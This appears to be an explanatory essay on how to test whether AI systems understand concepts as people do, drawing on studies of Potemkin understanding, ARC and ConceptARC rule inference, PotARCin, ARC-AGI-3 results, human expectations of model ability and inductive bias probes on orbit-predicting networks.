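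To see whether this happens, they asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified roughly 27% of examples, where guessing would have got half wrong. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the score for guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

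All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Some of the failures may also have had incidental causes, such as trouble with counting syllables. But the problem with the exams remains. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a high score still predicts success on similar questions, but inferring that a model can use the concept in other ways assumes that it misunderstands concepts as people do. Anyone who accepts an unfamiliar method on its results therefore needs to test it more widely than they would test a person.

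### Features that people cannot see

A well-known experiment from 2019 showed how much a useful method can differ from human perception. Researchers already knew that they could make a network call a dog a cat by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suspected that the network was responding to something real in the image, though many regarded the error as a malfunction.

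They altered a large set of photographs in this way and gave each one the label that the network now preferred, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. With ten categories and false labels picked at random, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. In a harder version, they chose the same false label for every photograph in a category, so that anything visible pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored about 44%. It must have learned from the alterations that people could not see, and these must carry information about real cats and dogs.

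In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some of these features may be real patterns that people don't perceive but science could use. Others may be artefacts of the way networks process images, and he argued that researchers need a theory to tell the two apart. A biologist might welcome a pattern of this kind in protein sequences. But a bank that uses a network to check photographs of identity documents has reason to worry, because the same features let someone change the network's answer with an alteration no clerk would spot.

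### Questions to ask about a use

Narrow competence has done best under conditions that many other uses lack. The rules of chess never change, a laboratory can test a predicted structure, and doctors could follow large numbers of patients who took aspirin. Someone judging a system can check whether its intended use has similar conditions.

A sensible first question is whether people can easily check the outputs, since a good check makes the system's method much less important. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that a neural network picked out with little explanation of how it worked. The evidence for halicin came from experiments, including tests on infected mice. In the original 2020 study, Stokes and colleagues tested the network's 99 top-ranked compounds, and 51 slowed the growth of the target bacterium. A method that was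 wrong about half the time was still very useful, because each mistake wasted only a laboratory test. Mathematicians can likewise use a proof assistant to check a proof, wherever it came from. A summary of a long report is harder to check, because the reader has to go through the whole report to find what the summary left out.

If nobody can check each output, the next best evidence is a large test under the conditions in which people will use the system. This works only while those conditions stay the same. New equipment, new kinds of customers or a new disease can make an old test misleading. Opponents can also make it misleading by looking for weaknesses, as they did with superhuman Go programs.

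The size of the test should depend on how much harm a rare error could do. If a system fails on average once in every *n* cases, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3*n* independent test cases without a failure. A buyer who wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 test cases without an error. A flawless run of 1,000 cases is compatible with an error rate of nearly three in 1,000, which may be fine for recommending films but would be alarming for calculating doses of a dangerous drug.

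Human concepts are most useful when errors have serious consequences and a large enough test is impossible, because experts can use what they already know to predict where a rule will fail. A radiologist who learned that a pneumonia program relied on a metal token would expect problems at other hospitals. She could not make that kind of prediction about a rule that had no counterpart in her own terms. Only testing can reveal the limits of such a rule, though its unfamiliarity does not make it worse.

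A buyer should also ask whether people will ever have to take over from the system. A chess player can take over a computer's game because everything that matters is on the board. But an engineer who takes over a half-finished repair to a power grid needs to know what fault the system diagnosed, which lines it ruled out and what it was about to do. The system has to explain this in the engineer's terms, even if it reached its conclusions by other means.

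The remaining question is whether people will decide where to trust the system by extrapolating from what they have seen it do. Most people use general-purpose language models this way, since no test covers everything they might ask. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use well if its reliability varies between similar tasks and users cannot tell which tasks it handles reliably.

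### How people judge what a model can do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use two imaginary models to show how a better model can be worse in practice. Both are perfect at arithmetic. The better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Users of the simpler model soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the better model may see it solve a hard calculus problem and assume that it can do all mathematics. If they then give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

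To study how people form such expectations, the researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind, so the researchers focused on pairs where people probably would, and collected 18,972 examples.

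People's expectations changed in fairly consistent ways, but the models did not always perform as expected. Seeing a correct answer to an economics calculation made people more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, yet Meta's Llama-2 answered the economics question correctly and then failed the arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

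Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched their answers. They gave each model a score based on

*y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and α says how much misplaced trust matters. When α is 1, the score suits someone who would use the model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first on this measure with 0.569. When α is 99, it suits someone who would insist on being 99% sure, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

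This reversal is the paper's best-known result, but the evidence for it is thin. At the stricter setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 sampled question pairs per model. The beliefs in this comparison were also estimates from BERT, a small language model the researchers had fine-tuned on the survey. BERT predicted reasonably well which pairs would change people's minds, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is safer to conclude that greater ability did not protect people from misplaced trust than that it made the problem worse.

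Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these mistakes because they expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) got 82% right and people 67%, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people found hard.

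In a follow-up, participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, seeing after each one whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would average 72%, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. Only 15% did so when the researchers presented it as a "black box", and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. There were fewer than 60 people in each group, but the result suggests that people form the wrong expectations of a system that looks human without having human strengths and weaknesses.

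*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, their predictions were closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require.

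Newer models still show the mismatch, though less starkly than in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" in spelling puzzles more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people solved, so human difficulty was a somewhat useful guide to model performance. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments got wrong.

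A system may not have to be human-like for people to predict it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones, then let them bid for the chance to use it. Average bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as the number of errors in ten examples rose from one to five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Both patterns were simple, which may be why people were not put off more by errors on easy diagrams, the less human-like pattern. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is nothing like a person but whose abilities everyone understands. To make a system predictable, a developer can therefore either make it behave more like people or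 make its strengths and weaknesses easy to learn.

### Two uses compared

The questions have very different answers for a program that screens compounds for new antibiotics and one that advises emergency-department nurses on which patients can safely wait.

| Question | Screening compounds | Advising on emergency patients |
|---|---|---|
| Can people check the outputs cheaply? | Yes, by laboratory tests | Only by examining the patient, which takes the time the program was meant to save |
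| Do conditions stay fixed? | Mostly, though unusual molecules may mislead it | No: patients, diseases and hospital practice change |
| What does a rare error cost? | A wasted test or a missed compound | Possibly a life |
| Must people take over? | Rarely, and without hurry | Yes, at any moment and under pressure |
| Do people extrapolate from what they have seen? | Little, because they test each suggestion | Yes, nurses will learn from past cases when to rely on it |

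For the screening program, narrow competence is enough. If two programs cost the same to run, the laboratory should choose the one that finds more working compounds, even if nobody can explain it. An explanation could still help chemists design better molecules. The program may overlook whole families of compounds without anyone noticing, so testing a few low-ranked compounds would be sensible.

The advice to nurses does call for shared concepts, mainly in what the program tells them. It should name the possible condition, such as a blood infection, and the signs of it in the patient, so that nurses can look for those signs themselves. This would also give patients who have to wait a reason for the decision. The hospital would still need to test the program on its own patients, and repeat the test when conditions change, because a program can name the right signs but give them the wrong weight.

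The program does not need to use human concepts at every step. It could include a component that detects heart trouble from patterns no cardiologist can see, provided the hospital has tested the component on enough of its own patients and the nurses know when not to rely on it.

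## Testing which rule a system has inferred

A hospital can't tell from a program's score whether the program shares its nurses' concepts, because a wrong rule can produce correct answers. Researchers have studied this problem most closely using the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

### How an ARC puzzle works

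Each puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, which pair a grid of coloured cells with the grid it turns into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds on one from its successor, ARC-AGI-2, whose rules have more steps.

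People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. Although the numbering is arbitrary, it gives a model information that people never see, such as which of two colours has the larger number.

Beger and colleagues give an example in the current version of *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The answer to one puzzle is the colour in the middle of the input, and a human participant stated the rule in those words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that appear least often, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted every demonstration and produced the right output. Anyone who looked only at the output would have concluded that Claude had used the concept "middle".

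### One concept in many forms

One way to expose a shortcut is to test the same concept in many different puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tried this with RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on an IQ test. The solver sees a three-by-three matrix of shapes with one missing and picks the missing piece from eight choices. Researchers already knew that RAVEN allowed a shortcut. Its makers had created the wrong choices by altering the right one, so the right one usually had the most common shape, size and colour. Networks that saw only the choices could score over 90%.

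Odouard and Mitchell trained two programs that could not use this shortcut, then wrote new puzzles about sameness and progression. The better program scored 89% on the standard test, but 62% on sameness and 68% on progression. The researchers thought the new puzzles would be easy for people but did not check, so part of the fall may be because the puzzles were harder. They also tested the program that had come second in the first ARC contest. It had solved a puzzle about moving objects to a boundary, but it solved only one of their 12 variations on "boundary".

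Mitchell and others then built ConceptARC on the same plan. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts and three test grids for each puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks.

### What the stated rules revealed

Beger and colleagues gave these tasks to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt at each task and had to give an output grid and a rule in words. The team graded a rule as intended if it matched the one the designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. For comparison, the team also graded rules that people had written for an earlier ConceptARC study.

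In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. A human participant gave this rule, and Claude's answer was the same except that it referred to "colored regions". Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number representing their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but was not the intended rule, so the graders classed it as unintended. It gave the wrong output for the test grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit the demonstrations.

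The results below are for models that received the grids as text and could write and run Python code.

| | Correct outputs | Intended rule, as a share of correct outputs | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (saw images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
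| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

The o3 model scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct outputs came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% of people's.

Converted into counts, the percentages show that o3 stated the intended rule on 275 of the 480 tasks and got 264 of those outputs right, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule on 137 tasks and got 76 right, or 55%. Claude stated the intended rule on 276 tasks, one more than o3, but its score was 20 points lower. o3 scored higher because it was better at applying the intended rules and at finding other rules that happened to work.

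The gap between 96% and 55% supports the human-likeness claim more than the reliability claim, because the designers used their intended rule to decide which outputs were right. Like "grue", a rule that fits every demonstration but gives different outputs on new cases is wrong only in that people would not have chosen it.

The unintended rules were also a mixed group. In one puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by how thinly its cells were spread, which would fail if the bottom shape were drawn more densely. In a puzzle about "inside" and "outside", Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. A mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way. The team graded rules by comparing them with the designers' and did not systematically run them on further grids. The grade "unintended" could therefore cover either a fragile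 shortcut or a general method that people don't happen to use, and treating the two alike would be a bias against methods unlike our own.

When the tasks used images instead of digits, the scores fell sharply and now understated how well the models had inferred the rules. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks but produced the right output on only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and such errors appeared in nearly half of o3's answers. Scores can therefore underestimate a system's grasp of a concept as well as overestimate it.

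### How far to trust the comparison

The human figures are the weakest part of the study. For about 19% of people's correct outputs, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost level with o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the classifiable rules were intended. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong outputs, where misunderstandings would be most common.

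People saw coloured pictures while the models read digits, so people could not use numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have used such shortcuts if they had seen digits, but say this does not affect their argument about what high scores prove.

The grading was fairly consistent. When four team members independently graded 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time. The models were less consistent than the graders. Over three runs on 48 tasks, each model's overall rates stayed much the same, but its rule got the same grade all three times on only 54% to 56% of tasks. The stated rule matched the output grid more than 90% of the time, though a model can state a rule that matches its output without having used that rule to produce it.

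All three models are now old, but a small test on a later one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, supports the same conclusion. The team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which doesn't change the puzzles themselves. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles had made the model's skill depend on the digits. Punctuation may also just be harder for a language model to read.

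The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC contests, found a more direct sign of such training. Its prompt for Google's Gemini 3 mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The foundation believes developers have trained their models on very large numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or by design. If so, a good score may partly reflect practice on those puzzles.

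### Potemkin understanding

People also infer rules that the designers did not intend. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who on average solved 80% to 90% of them within three attempts. Different people often gave the same wrong answer. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people drew the right output at the first attempt, and more drew one of three wrong outputs.

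These shared errors fit the assumption behind ordinary exams, that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this assumption by treating each way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of functions that people might have in their heads. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that anyone whose function is in *F*ₕ and who answers them all correctly must have *f*\*. For a haiku, asking for a definition might be enough.

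A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its function is not *f*\*. (The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.) The keystone questions by definition rule out every human misunderstanding, so this can't happen to a person, but a model can misunderstand in ways that people don't.

The experiment in which models defined concepts correctly and then misused them was one test of which rule the models had inferred. To find out whether the models had a slightly wrong but stable idea of a concept, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example, then asked it separately which one it had given. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. In another test, models that had just answered a question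 correctly wrote and answered new questions on the same topic, then marked their answers. o3-mini's marks conflicted with its own answers about a third of the time, so a model can look coherent on one test but not on another.

Nobody gave these tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues looked through the mistakes and judged that someone who understood the concept would not make them. That is believable for lines that don't rhyme, but less obvious for a difficult exercise in game theory.

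### Five uses of one rule

In September 2026 three members of the ConceptARC team applied the same idea to ARC. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, argue that someone who has really learned a rule can do more with it than produce one output. They test five further uses:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** say whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
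- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** given an output, find an input that would lead to it.

For each puzzle, one program produces fresh examples and another checks the answers, so nobody has to grade rules by hand. The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new puzzles they wrote.

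| Model | Output, public puzzles | All five uses, public puzzles | Independence baseline | Output, new puzzles | All five uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

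Multiplying success rates accounts for much of the drop from 63–89% to 21–58%. A solver who succeeds at each of five uses 80% of the time, independently, will succeed at all five only 33% of the time. The independence baseline is the product of a model's actual success rates on the five uses. GPT-5.4's rates were 73.6%, 83.8%, 77.2%, 84.0% and 85.1%, which give a baseline of 34.0%.

A model that either had a rule or lacked it would be expected to succeed or fail on the same puzzles across all five uses, as far as possible. In that case, GPT-5.4 would have passed all five about as often as it passed its weakest one, 73.6% of the time. It passed all five 46.6% of the time, about a third of the way from the baseline to that ceiling. Gemini got about halfway. The models' grasp of a rule carried over only partly from one use to another.

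The extra uses also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest output score on the public puzzles, 24 points below Claude, but did about as well as Claude on all five uses. A buyer who needed a rule that works in several ways would therefore have learned little from the output score.

It is less certain whether testing different uses exposes more failures than repeating the same one. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five uses. Trying each use once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. Without the generation task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so that task accounted for nearly all the difference. Repetition alone also exposed failures, as GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten new rounds on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

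### Do the models contradict themselves?

The self-consistency result seems to be the clearest sign of Potemkin understanding. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle, Beger, Yi and Mitchell checked whether the program agreed with the model's other answers about that puzzle. On the public puzzles, it agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones; on the new puzzles, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%. Most of the mistakes therefore did not come from applying one rule consistently.

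A correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, so this contrast is less surprising than it looks. The frequency of wrong answers is more informative. By the paper's counts, when a model had written a correct program for a public puzzle, it misjudged 7% of the pairs it had to classify, failed 10% of the inversions and got 16% of its own invented pairs wrong. On the new puzzles, these rates were 19%, 30% and 40%, though they are based on only 128 correct programs.

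Each use also began in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to infer the rule again. It may have inferred a different rule the second time, which the repeated runs on ConceptARC suggest is common. Inferring a different rule would still be a problem for a user who expects the same one every time, but it is a different fault from failing to follow a rule already inferred. Asking for all five uses in one conversation could help to distinguish the two faults.

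### The missing human comparison

The 1–8% figure on the new puzzles is hard to interpret because nobody knows what people would score. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author produced the right output. They did not run a formal study with outsiders, and their colleagues' check covered only the output, so it gives no human score for the five uses.

People might pass all five uses less often than expected. They got 73% of ConceptARC outputs right at the first attempt. Someone who succeeded at each use 73% of the time would pass all five about 21% of the time if the successes were independent, and at most 73% of the time if they were not. The models' results on the public puzzles fall within or very close to that range. This is only an illustration because the puzzles are different, but it suggests that people could also score low on all five uses together.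 Most people also can't write Python, so a fair study would need to give them another way to state a rule precisely.

Some of the labels are also debatable, because a pair of grids that breaks the official rule may still follow another rule that fits the demonstrations. The models were worst at rejecting wrong outputs made by people, accepting between 47% and 71% of them on the new puzzles. Some of those outputs may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous puzzle. A program that rejected every pair would have passed the classification task on 16% of the new puzzles, more than MiniMax's 14% and not far below Gemini's 19%.

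### What success on ARC-AGI-3 settles

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, are small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out even the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned on earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

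The foundation scores each level by dividing a human player's move count by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that takes 100 moves where a person took 10 gets 1%. This gives almost no credit for blind trial and error. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four frontier models tested.

The test set-up partly explains the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official version, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older material. The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results on a standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes,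 and an adapted one, where it also keeps its hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 98.6% on the adapted one, both at the highest effort setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted set-up, the figure listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

These scores show that frontier models can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game and use them efficiently. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. A rule that fitted only the first level would soon have failed. This is better evidence of a general method than one correct output grid, because the method keeps working as the situation changes. Within months, these results refuted any conclusion from the March 2026 scores that such models could not adapt.

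The scores do not show whether the model used the rules a person would have used, because the test counts only moves and does not require the model to state a rule. GPT-6 Astra's notes show a little of its reasoning. It invented a shorthand with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which refers to moving parts by their colour numbers. Extending and retracting are human-recognisable abstractions, even if the notation takes some learning. But the near-perfect scores came from the set-up in which much of the reasoning was hidden, and the model did much worse when it had to rely on notes that people can read.

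The comparison with people also depends on how human success is measured. The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Its typical player for each level is based only on people who completed that level. On ARC-AGI-2, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the average participant scored 66%, though five to ten people working together would get every puzzle right.

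The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The scores also do not answer PotARCin's question. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on all five uses and also scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Their successors may have overcome both weaknesses or only one.

### A short protocol

Someone who wants to know which rule a particular system has inferred can run a modest version of these tests.

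1. Choose a concept that the intended use depends on and write new examples of it. Keep them private, since the system may have trained on anything public.
2. For each set of examples, write down the intended rule and at least one rival that also fits. Choose test cases where the two give different answers. If the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, for instance, put the smallest objects in the middle.
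3. Change details that should not matter, such as the numbers that stand for colours, the order of the examples or the wording. Where possible, present the same cases as both text and images.
4. Ask for the answer and the rule, then for at least two other uses of the rule, such as spotting a violation and repairing it. Do this both in one conversation and in separate ones.
5. Repeat everything at least three times, with the set-up and effort level that the real users will have.
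6. Give the same material, in the same form, to people who had no part in writing it. Collect their rules for wrong answers as well as right ones, and ask again when a rule is unclear.
7. Have two people grade the rules without knowing whether each came from a person or a machine. Run every unintended rule on further cases to see whether it is a shortcut or a sound alternative.
8. Report each use separately, beside the independence baseline and the score that a fixed answer would get. About 50 classifiable rules from each side are usually enough to detect a gap as wide as 27% against 7%, but a gap of 27% against 20% would take nearly 600.

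## Testing whether a skill carries over to a new task

A system can do one task perfectly with a rule that fails on the next. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre. The pull on the object might weaken with the square of its distance from the centre, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to that distance, like the pull of a stretched spring. If the two pulls are equal at the radius of the circle, both laws produce exactly the same orbit, so no recording of it can show which law is true. Releasing the object from rest at twice that radius would distinguish the laws, because the spring-like pull there is eight times as strong as the gravity-like one.

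ARC puzzles test a rule on new cases of the same task, and PotARCin tests several uses of the rule. Researchers can also give a system a different task and see what carries over from the old one.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, the inductive bias probe. It starts with a trained network and a guess about the states underlying its data, such as the positions of the pieces in a game. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on those states. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on a few examples of each task, then look at each copy's answers for other inputs. A few examples never determine the remaining answers, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, so how the network fills them in reveals its inductive bias.

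A network that organises its inputs by state should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state, and often differently if they lead to different states. When every answer is 0 or 1, two formulas measure these tendencies:

R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *x* and *x*′ are in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *x* and *x*′ are in different states)

Here *m*(*x*) is the fine-tuned network's answer for input *x*, and the probabilities are averages over all the small tasks and pairs of inputs. IB stands for inductive bias, R for respecting states and D for distinguishing them.

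In a toy example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right or stay put. The inputs "right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both end at position 3. Each task labels positions 2 and 3 independently as 0 or 1 at random, giving four equally likely tasks. The learner sees the labels of "right" and "right, right, stay" and must predict the other two. The table shows the answers of one learner that uses the final position and another that uses the last move, with the four inputs in the order they were introduced.

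| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Answers by position | Answers by last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both learners get the labelled examples right in every task. The one that goes by position always gives the same answer for two inputs at the same position, so its R-IB is 1. Its answers for different positions match in the two of the four tasks where the labels are equal, so its D-IB is 0.5, which is as high as a perfect learner can be expected to score. The learner that goes by the last move gives the same answer for two inputs at the same position only half the time, so its R-IB is 0.5. Its answers for different positions match three-quarters of the time, so its D-IB is 0.25.

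Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A tester needs both, because a learner that gave every input the same answer would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, and one that guessed at random would score the reverse.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets each. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet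 would not move.

The underlying states here are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Since these vary continuously, the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true states. They made 100 small tasks of 100 examples each and checked whether inputs that the oracle treated as similar were also similar for the network. They mostly were not, and the network gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

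The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor, even though the researchers had scaled the forces so that the network needed only each planet's direction and relative distance from the sun, and no masses.

Next the researchers fine-tuned the model on force data from a larger set of simulated systems. They then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's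 predictions, it returned Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions followed no simple formula, the search would have returned whichever formula happened to fit each draw. The result is therefore good evidence that the network had not found Newton's law, but it does little to show that the network had several laws of its own.

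Three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. The researchers gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of those positions, and asked it to fill in the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were far off, though models like these can easily recite Newton's law.

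Newer models are better at finding laws, but a good fit is still weak evidence that they have found the right one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from current science, each in two versions. In one, the model proposed a formula for real data. In the other, it ran experiments in a simulator to find a hidden law, a new variation on a published formula. GPT-6 scored highest on the hidden laws, at 72%, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5, but a model could score 50% by giving only the published formula.

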